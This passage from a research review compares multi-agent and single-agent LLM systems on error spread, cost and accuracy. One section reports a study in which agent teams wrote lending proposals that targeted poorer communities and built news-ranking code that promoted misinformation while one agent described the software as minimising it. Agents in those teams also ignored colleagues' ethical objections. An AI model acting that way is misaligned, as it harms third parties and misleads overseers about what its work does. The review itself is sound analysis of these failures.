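In a debate, agents at least start with separate answers, but in most assistants, later agents build on what earlier ones report. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat the spread of a false statement through such a team somewhat like an infection. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions in six common frameworks, and counted how many agents came to rely on it.

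In five of the six, every agent eventually did, even where the team included a reviewer. The speed depended on how the agents were connected:

- **In a chain**, where each agent hands its work to the next, the error advanced one step at a time.
- **Around a hub**, it jumped to all the workers as soon as the central agent accepted it.
- **In a mesh**, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly everyone within three steps.

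Repetition makes an error more convincing. If one message persuades an agent with probability β, and k colleagues repeat the claim independently, the chance that the agent accepts it in that round is

1 − (1 − β)^k

For the mesh, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. An agent that hears the claim from three colleagues would then accept it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. This calculation treats the colleagues as independent, but in practice they are not, since all three may be repeating the same source. The researchers also estimated that agents almost never dropped the claim without outside help, whatever the arrangement.

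How far an error spreads also depends on which agent makes it. In the LangGraph framework, an error that began with the hub spread to the whole team, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of the team on average. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A hub can therefore contain a worker's mistake by not accepting it, but nothing contains the hub's own mistakes. In their comparison of five architectures, Kim, Gu and colleagues also measured how much errors grow.

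These experiments may overstate how far ordinary mistakes spread, because the false notice was part of the models' instructions, which models are trained to follow. When the researchers put a bare false claim into a message instead, it rarely reached the final product. The main exception was MetaGPT on logic and calculation tasks, where the claim reached the final product in 46.7% of runs.

#### What limits the spread

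Early correction leaves less work to redo. In one test, a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth came after about four. The agents also need something to check against. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that reached a confident probability because no later stage checked whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance.

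Xie and colleagues built a checker that reads every message before delivery. It splits the message into single claims and compares each with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that match and returns contradictory ones to the sender with the evidence against them. Depending on the setting, it either looks up the remaining claims or passes them on marked as uncertain.

In tests with planted falsehoods, the three settings kept the false claim out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs on average. The strictest setting used about 2.7 times as many tokens per usable result as the one that used the fewest. A version that flagged false claims but still let them through barely helped, protecting 3.1% of runs compared with 2.2% with no checker.

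### Five nights of sleep divided by seven

A health assistant with the three specialists from Google's prototype could pass on a mistake in the same way. Suppose a user asks why she is tired and what she should change:

1. Her watch recorded 7.2, 7.0, 6.9, 7.1 and 6.8 hours of sleep on five nights. On the other two, it was on its charger. The total is 35 hours, so the average is 7.0.
2. The data agent's code fills the two gaps with zeros, divides 35 by 7 and reports an average of 5.0 hours.
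3. The knowledge agent receives this figure. It correctly explains that adults need at least seven hours and that short sleep causes tiredness.
4. The coach receives both findings, tells the user that she is two hours short each night and suggests going to bed two hours earlier.
5. A review compares the coach's draft with the findings and sees no conflict.

All three agents now agree, but only the data agent has seen the records. The knowledge agent's statement is true, which makes the false figure more convincing. In Google's tests, the data agent lost about a third of the points available for checking whether there were enough data, so a mistake of this kind is plausible.

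The error is easiest to stop at the first handoff. The average covers seven nights but only five are on record, so a program could compare the two counts and return the result to the data agent. Without that check, the data agent could report the lowest value along with the average, and a coach that reads "lowest night: 0 hours" would have a reason to ask about it. The user is the only other independent source. If she says that she usually sleeps seven hours, the coach has to treat this as evidence against the figure rather than as a sign that she misjudges her sleep.

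A single agent could write the same faulty code, but it would still have the blank nights in its context when it wrote the advice.

#### Failures that raise no alarm

The sleep example would produce no error message, because the code runs, every agent replies and the conversation ends normally. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that records runs of multi-agent systems in a common format and applied it to 12 example systems. They argue that the usual logs of response times, tool calls and token costs omit what a developer most needs: why an agent retried, what kind of failure it met and how good its output was.

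Repeating a run may not help either. When Ma and colleagues ran the same system several times, the pattern of which agents called which stayed stable, but the order of the calls changed. They also cite a survey in which 75% of teams that had deployed such systems evaluated them with user feedback and live comparisons instead of formal benchmarks. But the user in the sleep example might never complain, because advice to sleep more sounds reasonable.

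Even with a full transcript, the cause of a failure can be hard to establish. Cemri and colleagues warn that a model labelling transcripts may confuse failures with similar symptoms. When Pitre and colleagues had a model judge the same debates twice, its judgements on whether the group had settled too early matched in only 81% of cases. For the wrong sleep average, a judge could reasonably blame the data agent for its code, the orchestrator for not asking how many nights the average covered, or the coach for not questioning it.

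### Better at the task, worse on ethics

A team can also complete its task while ignoring a constraint that a single agent would have respected. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this on 12 tasks in which ethical conduct costs money. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude Opus 4.1 for both the teams and the single agents.

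In ten tasks, the agents wrote consulting proposals based on conduct that US regulators had penalised. One client, a bank, wants higher lending profits and mentions that poorer households and some minority communities pay the most in fees. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommends news articles, and false stories attract more views. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

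The researchers scored each result from 0 to 1 on business goals and on ethics. For the proposals, model judges applied a rubric based on the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the software, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

| Task | Team's business score compared with a single agent | Team's ethics score compared with a single agent |
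|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 |

Single agents refused the consulting tasks more often than teams did, and each refusal received the full ethics score. When the researchers excluded refusals, 78% of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams remained. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored single agents higher on ethics, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams.

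The two scores are not independent, because a proposal loses marks on the business rubric if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. Part of the teams' lead therefore came from their willingness to do what the client asked. The teams probably also used more computation. Shen and colleagues told the single agent to imagine a discussion among the team's roles, which they listed for it, and allowed it extra iterations on the software tasks, but they did not match token budgets.

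#### How the constraint got lost

In the transcripts, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider them. Colleagues often ignored the objections and then stopped emailing the agents who had raised them. Others added a caveat to the harmful proposal instead of rejecting it. One bank proposal still targeted low-income postal areas but included a plan to document its business reasons for regulators.

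In one run of the news task, an agent described the software as minimising misinformation. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent on the same run. Changing the structure of the consulting teams made little difference across 90 variations.

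A health assistant has constraints like this too. If a user has told the coaching agent that she is recovering from an eating disorder, a nutrition agent that receives only a request for a daily calorie target may well supply one. To prevent this, the orchestrator would have to include the constraint in every brief where it could matter.

### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not eliminate the failures in MAST. They argue mainly that redesigning ChatDev improved its results with the same model, and that organisations of capable people also fail when badly structured. These points show that design matters, but not how much a better model would reduce the failures.

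Their own data allow a partial test. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks each, using two open models, CodeLlama 7B and the much stronger Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The table shows how many runs had each failure.

| Failure | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts to another task | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
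| Repeats steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Does not recognise when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Stops too early | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
| Average number of failure types per run | 8.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

The stronger model cut failures by nearly two-thirds in both systems, though MetaGPT stopped too early more often with it. With Qwen, ChatDev did not recognise when to stop in 94 runs, compared with only 3 for MetaGPT. Both systems used the same model, so the cause must lie in how ChatDev runs its conversations.

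Other failures occur when weak models get the format of the team's messages wrong. *MASLab* (2025) examined a team that runs on a 14-billion-parameter model and has to list its members in a set format before it starts. It attributes more than half of the team's failures on two of three benchmarks to format errors. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, teams built on GPT-5-mini often sent emails in the wrong format and did worse than single agents on business goals. A stronger model or a program that enforces the format would probably prevent most of these errors.

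Ma and colleagues found that larger models gave inconsistent gains across their example systems, and that architecture had more influence on cost and reliability. A better model also cannot use a fact it never receives. If the data agent reports only an average of 5.0 hours, even an excellent coach can only guess that two nights are missing.

In the most informative test, Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 in both the team and the single agent. The ethics gap between them fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on sepsis treatment. On news recommendations, teams and single agents became more careful by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. The teams' lead in business score on the consulting proposals also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06.

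## The Google and MIT comparison of five architectures

Most of the failure studies recorded only teams, but in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT gave the same tasks and tools to a single agent and to four kinds of team. They repeated this with nine models.

Teams did much better than the single agent at financial analysis, much worse at step-by-step planning, and about the same on average. The study is best known for finding that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of its tasks. The finding is fairly well supported as a warning against using teams where one agent is already strong, but the evidence that weaker agents gain from teamwork is limited. No agent had its own expert instructions or tools, so the study tests coordination and provides little evidence about specialised sub-agents.

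### What the experiment held constant

Yubin Kim, who also led the work on MDAgents, ran the study with colleagues including A. Ali Heydari and Ken Gu, the two researchers listed first on the paper about Google's Personal Health Agent. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, where a configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark. A later version added two benchmarks and reached 260. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives the same headline figures. The numbers below come from the 260-configuration preprint unless the text names another version.

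The comparison used three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). Each model ran as a single agent and in the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid architectures. Teams had three working agents, plus an orchestrator where the design called for one. In the independent teams, the aggregator joined the three answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so this design is weaker than the majority voting that did well in the debate experiments.

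All systems had the same tools and task prompts, but it is less clear whether they had the same compute. Kim and colleagues state that they matched the total number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per task. But according to their appendix, they limited the single agent to 10 steps, while three sub-agents taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralised teams 27.7. The two solved almost the same share of tasks (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent's success per 1,000 tokens was three times as high, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

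By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule on budgets, this makes the teams' losses more convincing than their gains.

### Results by task

The table shows the average share of tasks solved. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is a rise of 28 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Task | Tools | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
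| Finance Agent | Questions for an entry-level financial analyst | 5 | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combining information from several websites | 3 | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and scheduling | 16 | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 2 | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
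| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 7 | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 4 | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Averaged over all tasks and team designs, the change was −0.3%, because losses in planning cancelled gains in financial analysis. On the other five benchmarks, the published averages imply a mean change of about −15%.

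#### Why planning got worse

Kim and colleagues use recorded runs to explain the contrast. In one PlanCraft task, an agent has to make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone. The single agent took three turns to look up the recipe (six blocks in two rows of three), move the blocks to the crafting grid and make the wall.

A centralised team split the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third did the crafting. The messages between them used up tokens, though the job had almost nothing to divide and each step depended on the one before.

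#### Why financial analysis got better

In the financial example, the single agent searched for news of a merger and found only surface information. It then searched company filings in little depth, and its further searches in turns three to seven were still too limited. In the centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered filings and a third covered the effect on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. As in Anthropic's board-member example, the agents could work on separate parts of the question at the same time.

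Most of this gain did not need coordination, though. Independent agents, which never exchanged messages, scored 57% higher than the single agent. That accounts for about 20 of the 28 points, and the orchestrator added the other eight. The first 20 points may come from wider searching, extra compute or both. A single agent allowed more than 10 steps might have closed some of the gap.

Difficulty alone does not explain which tasks suit a team. Kim and colleagues rated each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and concluded that teams help below about 0.40. But teams helped on Finance Agent, which is just above that threshold at 0.407, and not on PlanCraft, which has nearly the same score at 0.419. The complexity score is also partly based on how much teams struggled with the task, so it is not an independent predictor of the results. A better guide is whether the parts of a task can be done separately,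 which a builder can judge before running anything.

### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues define two quantities with almost the same name. Task-level error amplification is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's error rate. A value below 1 means the team fails less often.

For centralised teams on Finance Agent, the error rates were 36.9% for the team and 65.1% for the single agent:

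0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57

The team avoided 43% of the single agent's failures. For independent teams on PlanCraft, the figures were 83.0% and 43.2%:

0.830 / 0.432 = 1.92

Here the team failed almost twice as often.

The error amplification factors that people usually quote are much larger, at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. In Google's January 2026 announcement, Kim and colleagues describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and present the orchestrator as a safety feature because it cuts the factor from 17.2 to 4.4.

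The paper calls these numbers trace-level factors and describes them as estimates, made from the tokens in recorded runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not give a formula. The description seems inconsistent with the paper's count of errors, in which independent teams have no coordination failures because they do not coordinate. The numbers cannot be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.9.

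The paper's direct counts of factual errors are more useful. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than single agents. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer on average, and 31.4% fewer on Finance Agent, where answers are numbers that another agent can verify. Centralised teams left out previously established facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. This goes against the evidence that orchestrators lose information at handoff, and suggests that an orchestrator that reviews everything at the end can recover some of what a single agent with a long context overlooks.

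Trace-level factors also do little to predict success in the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results. Neither the factor itself (p = 0.66) nor its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33) had a significant effect. Its combination with the single agent's score was significant, and Kim and colleagues highlight this in the published version. But each architecture has the same factor on every benchmark, so this result may show only that architectures with high factors lose more performance where a single agent is already strong, whatever the cause.

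### The 45% threshold

The same equation is the source of the 45% threshold. Three of its terms involve the number of agents. The calculation of the threshold leaves out the smallest, which concerns duplicated work. The other two make the effect of adding agents proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, counted in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that point extra agents should help, and above it they should do harm. The proposed reason is that a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination costs as much as ever.

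The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the 0.236 held fixed, that range puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.004 if all 260 configurations are independent, but configurations on the same benchmark resemble one another, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.105.

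The paper treats the threshold as its most robust finding because a related term, the single agent's score, remains significant after the correction. That term's positive coefficient (0.250) shows that all the architectures tend to score higher on tasks where a single agent scores well, but it does not show that extra agents stop helping on those tasks.

#### Fifteen correct predictions out of sixteen

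The main test of the threshold uses SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues compared the single agent with the best of the four teams for eight models on each benchmark, and the threshold correctly predicted which would do better in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent scored 65% and a decentralised team scored 70%.

Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the scores favours the teams, and nobody building an assistant can do that in advance. The table instead gives counts for a builder who commits to a centralised team from the start. It uses the paper's scores for each model, including Gemini 3 Flash, which is also in the published averages.

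| Single agent's score | Comparisons | Best of four teams ahead | Centralised team ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 45% or higher | 9 | 1 | 0 |

When the single agent scored above the threshold, the centralised team never beat it. Below the threshold, the team won five times, tied twice and lost twice, so a weak single agent gives little reason to expect a gain from a team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the same 18 comparisons and found that the centralised team scored 4.2 points lower than the single agent on average.

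The samples are also small. Each score on these two benchmarks comes from 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points and a typical confidence interval extends about 20 points either way. Below the threshold, three of the best team's nine wins are by a single task. Kim and colleagues also used these benchmarks to fit the final equation, so this is not a test on new data.

Chance can produce the pattern even if teams make no difference. Suppose a single agent usually solves 6 tasks out of 20 but has an unlucky run and solves 3. A team that solves its usual 6 now appears to have doubled the score. If the single agent had a lucky run instead, the same team would appear to do harm. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that gains measured this way tend to shrink as the single agent's score rises, even if the true gain is the same for weak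 and strong agents. They also simulated tests of this size in which teams helped weak agents more. A score of 15 out of 16 occurred only 4% of the time, so the original result is probably partly due to luck or to the choice of the best team.

In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That description is fair for cases above the threshold, since a builder whose single agent already solves most of its tasks has good reason not to add more agents.

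### Choosing an architecture by equation

Kim and colleagues also claim that the full equation can be used to choose an architecture. Given a language model's general ability, the number of tools and the single agent's score, it picked the best architecture for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit. Random choice would be right for 20%, and a statistical model based only on the language model's ability was right for 54%.

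The equation is much worse at predicting scores. The full version, with 20 parameters, has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that it explains about 37% of the variation in scores in data left out of the fit. A version with only four parameters, based on model ability, number of tools and number of agents, reaches 0.360. The full version's R² varies by about 0.17 between rounds of testing, so the difference of 0.013 is not meaningful. AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. The full version's AIC of −236.3 is the worst of the four versions compared, although the paper's caption calls it the best.

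The coordination measures add so little because message density, redundancy, overhead and error amplification each have one value per architecture, which the researchers applied to every benchmark. They therefore contain no more information about a particular run than the name of its architecture does.

The 87% needs several qualifications. The researchers tested the equation by holding out individual configurations, so the data used to fit it usually still contained the same model on the same benchmark in other architectures. They acknowledge that the equation has trouble predicting scores for a whole benchmark outside its data. In Google's announcement, Kim and colleagues gave the same 87% for the earlier equation, which covered four benchmarks and had an R² of 0.513. The paper does not explain why the selection rate stayed the same when adding two more benchmarks made the equation fit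 noticeably worse.

#### Many tools or few

Google's announcement describes a trade-off between tools and coordination, in which the performance penalty for using teams grows with the number of tools. The evidence is mixed, since the effect is statistically significant if all configurations count as independent (p = 0.002) but not after correcting for shared benchmarks (p = 0.205). There are only six benchmarks, each with its own number of tools, so the effect of tool count cannot be separated from other differences between the benchmarks, such as those between office work and Minecraft.

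The paper's results are also mixed. On Workbench, which has the most tools, decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest, centralised teams did much worse, and Kim and colleagues attribute that to the small number of tools. Their discussion of overhead gives hybrid teams a success rate of 21% on Workbench, but their main results give about 62%, which is 1.2% behind the single agent. They also recommend a decentralised team for a task with 16 tools and a single-agent score of 63%, which the 45% threshold would rule out.

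### Team size and mixed models

More agents need many more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for a team of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. The researchers conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. The formula comes from averages for whole architectures, so it mixes the effects of team size and of how the agents communicate. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little after five in a centralised team. The limit therefore seems to depend on the model and may be higher than four.

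The researchers also mixed strong and weak models in one team on BrowseComp-Plus. In centralised teams, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak sub-agents for all three companies' models, but only by 2 to 5 points, or a few questions out of 100. Anthropic's research system instead uses the stronger model as the orchestrator. Nearly all the mixed centralised teams did worse than teams using only the stronger model. For Claude this comparison is unclear, because the paper gives the all-strong team a score of 32% in one place and implies 43% in another.

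### The check on newer models

Kim and colleagues tested the equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which were more capable than any model in the original data. They used only BrowseComp-Plus. The equation chose the hybrid architecture for all three and predicted a score of 56% each time.

| Model | Single agent | Hybrid team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 39% | 48% |
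| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% |

The choice was wrong every time, and for GPT-5.2 it was worse than using a single agent. The researchers suggest that the equation extrapolates the benefit of model ability too far and underestimates the coordination overhead of hybrid teams. By their count, 11 of 15 checks supported the paper's qualitative findings, including that centralised or decentralised teams do best.

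The 45% threshold predicted these results better than the equation did. The two Gemini models, well below the threshold, gained 14 points from their best teams, while GPT-5.2, right at it, gained three. Centralised teams had gained almost nothing on this benchmark with the original nine models, but with these newer ones they scored about 8 points higher than the single agents on average. This does not support a simple reading of the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The gain depended on how well the model did on this task, and a generally stronger model can still be weak at web research. All three newer models have since been superseded.

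### A test with simulated customers

The original benchmarks give an agent a task to complete without talking to a user. Yang and Shi tested the threshold in conversations, which are closer to what a health assistant does. They used τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and the agent has to follow the company's policy. The customer reveals information gradually, so nobody can divide up the work at the start.

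In their centralised team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. All three ran on the same model as the single agent the team was compared with. Across the three kinds of company and several models, 13 comparisons passed the researchers' technical checks, each with 150 conversations per system. Teams could generate up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation used.

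The team did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons and tied in the other. The threshold correctly predicted a loss in all ten cases where the single agent was clearly above 45%, but always predicting a loss would have been just as accurate. In the two cases clearly below 45%, where the threshold predicts a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team tied in one of these cases, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and lost by 10 points in the other. Its only gain came in a case near the threshold, when a different model played the customer.

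However, the team was not a good example of a multi-agent design. Yang and Shi's orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and it sometimes ordered actions with tools that did not exist. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only 25% of the time. A fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment with it. In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 91% alone to 11% in the team, mostly because conversations ran out of tokens. A drop that large probably reflects the team's poor construction as well as the division of work itself.

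To separate the two, Yang and Shi had one agent follow the team's routine of planning and reviewing in a single context, with the team's token limit. In the two cases below 45%, this agent scored 36% and 27%, the team scored 12% and 19%, and the ordinary single agent scored 34% and 33%. The team's loss came either from dividing the work or from the orchestrator not knowing the tools, a handoff problem that division makes possible, rather than from the extra planning.

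Weak models may also be unable to work in a team. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether models did at least as well in teams as alone, for at least two team sizes. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed this test. If this holds more widely, teams help only when the model is good enough to cooperate but the task is still hard for it alone.

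### Identical agents and expert sub-agents

Kim and colleagues gave every agent the same tools and task prompt to isolate the effect of the architecture. An orchestrator could assign one agent to the news and another to company filings, but neither had a financial analyst's instructions or a tool the other lacked. The researchers list specialisation as a separate design choice and note that prompts tuned to each architecture might change the results.

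The sub-agents in Google's Personal Health Agent differ largely in their instructions, so an experiment in which all agents share one prompt cannot show whether separating those instructions helps. It can show how many extra turns and tokens a multi-agent arrangement uses, which is also relevant to specialised agents because they use extra turns and tokens too.

The contrast between planning and financial analysis is probably the most useful result for a health assistant. The question about last week's sleep resembles the diorite wall planning task, while a yearly review of training, food and medical records could be more like the financial questions.

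The 45% threshold is harder to apply because it needs a score that counts each answer as right or wrong, and a coaching conversation has none. The data agent has a rough equivalent, since its code passed 75.5% of the unit tests at the first attempt. Unit tests are easier than whole questions, but if a single agent does anywhere near that well on real requests, the threshold gives no reason to divide the analysis further.

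## Single agents given equal budgets or the same skills

The centralised teams in the Google and MIT comparison used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, and none of their agents had its own expert instructions. Other experiments address these two problems separately. Some give a single agent and a team the same reasoning budget, while others give a single agent the roles that a team would divide among its members.

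Given the same budget, a single agent usually answers multi-step questions at least as well as a team. It can also play the roles in most teams for less money, with little or no loss of accuracy. These results come mainly from short questions with one correct answer, so they apply more directly to analysing sleep data than to coaching.

### Six designs on one budget

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require linking several facts (for example, which river runs through the birthplace of a film's director). The published prompts include no documents and no search tool, so the models had to work from memory.

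Each system had a limit on thinking tokens, from 100 to 10,000 per question, and the teams split theirs among their agents. The table shows the average share of questions that four models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered correctly.

| Design | How it works | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Reasons once, then answers | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
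| Sequential team | A planner sets the steps, and each agent does one and passes on the result | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtask team | Agents work on independent parts at the same time | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Role team | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work separately | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | Two agents answer, then criticise each other | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer alone, and a judge picks one answer | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

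With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average score, though at 10,000 three of the teams were within a point of it. It also used less of its budget. With Qwen3 on MuSiQue and a budget of 10,000, the single agent used 1,462 thinking tokens on average and got 27.1% right, while the debating team used 4,465 and got 24.4%. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, coordination therefore brought no gain in that case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, scoring 45.8% with debate and 42.8% alone on MuSiQue with the same budget.

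Tran and Kiela also examined how Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned on 1,175 MuSiQue questions. Only the sequential team was right on 72 of them, and only the single agent was right on 124. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed but also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team wrote down the correct answer while reasoning and then gave a different one.

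Newer models have not given teams an advantage. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team.

#### Why teams led on the smallest budget

Teams clearly led only at 100 tokens, where debate scored 8 points higher than the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens leave no room for useful reasoning. Their detailed figures suggest that Gemini exceeded the limit, which is a further reason to discount it.

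Google describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, not a strict cap. On FRAMES, with a budget of 100 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 84 as a single agent and 317 as a debating team, by Google's count. The team got 64.9% right and the single agent 36.8%. Averaged over both question sets, debate beat the single agent by 13.8 points with the two Gemini models, but by only 2.2 with Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which kept to the limit.

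Google's count is unreliable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue at the largest budget, the count was nearly five times the length of the visible reasoning.

Tran and Kiela also tried a longer prompt that instructed the single agent to look for ambiguities in the question, consider at least two interpretations and choose one before answering. On MuSiQue at the smallest budget, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 26.3% to 35.2%, higher than any team's score. The longer prompt did not consistently help the open models.

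#### Other tests at equal compute

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. At comparable compute, debate scored only 1.3 points higher than a single agent that answers several times and takes the majority answer. Mixture-of-agents, in which models read and combine one another's drafts, scored 2.7 points higher. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test on the same questions with an open-weight model and found debate only 1.5 points behind majority voting.

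He also audited nine published studies. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents that had several attempts or a matched budget. Teams beat one quick answer from a single agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the lead disappeared once the single agent could answer several times.

### Why one agent should do at least as well

Tran and Kiela also argue that a single agent has an advantage in principle. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe.

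1. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's agents pass on. The team makes M from C and nothing else.
2. Mutual information, written I(Y;C), measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Since M comes only from C, the theorem gives I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).
3. Let P(C) be the lowest error rate that any reader of C could achieve, and P(M) the lowest for a reader of M. Take the best possible rule for answering from M. A reader of C can write the same messages that the team would have written and then apply that rule, with the same error rate.
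4. A reader of C may also have a better rule available, so P(C) ≤ P(M).

Suppose C is a table of sleep over seven nights, two of them blank, and M is the sentence "average sleep: 7.0 hours". A reader can calculate the average from the table but can't tell from the average that two nights are missing.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the reader makes perfect use of C and that the messages come only from C.

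### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

Models often make poor use of long contexts, so the first assumption can fail. Tran and Kiela tested this by letting Qwen3 reason about a MuSiQue question, altering the text of its reasoning, and then having it answer from the altered version. When they replaced 30% of the text with random words, the single agent led the sequential team by 24.3% to 21.7%, but at 70% the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words gave the team a smaller lead. Deleting 70% of them, or adding 30 irrelevant sentences, left the single agent ahead.

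These results are weak evidence about long contexts, because damaged reasoning is a different problem from having too much to read. The damage also affected only the thinking text, so the messages between the team's agents probably stayed intact.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model a task in which each step is more likely to fail as the context fills up. Handing over to a fresh agent shortens the context but loses some information. In this model, dividing the task helps when shorter contexts prevent more errors than the handoffs cause.

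Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, where each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context. They assume that a fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, and that a single agent fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff adds about 2 percentage points to the failure rate. On these figures, using a new agent for every transaction becomes more reliable than using a single agent at about 22 transactions.

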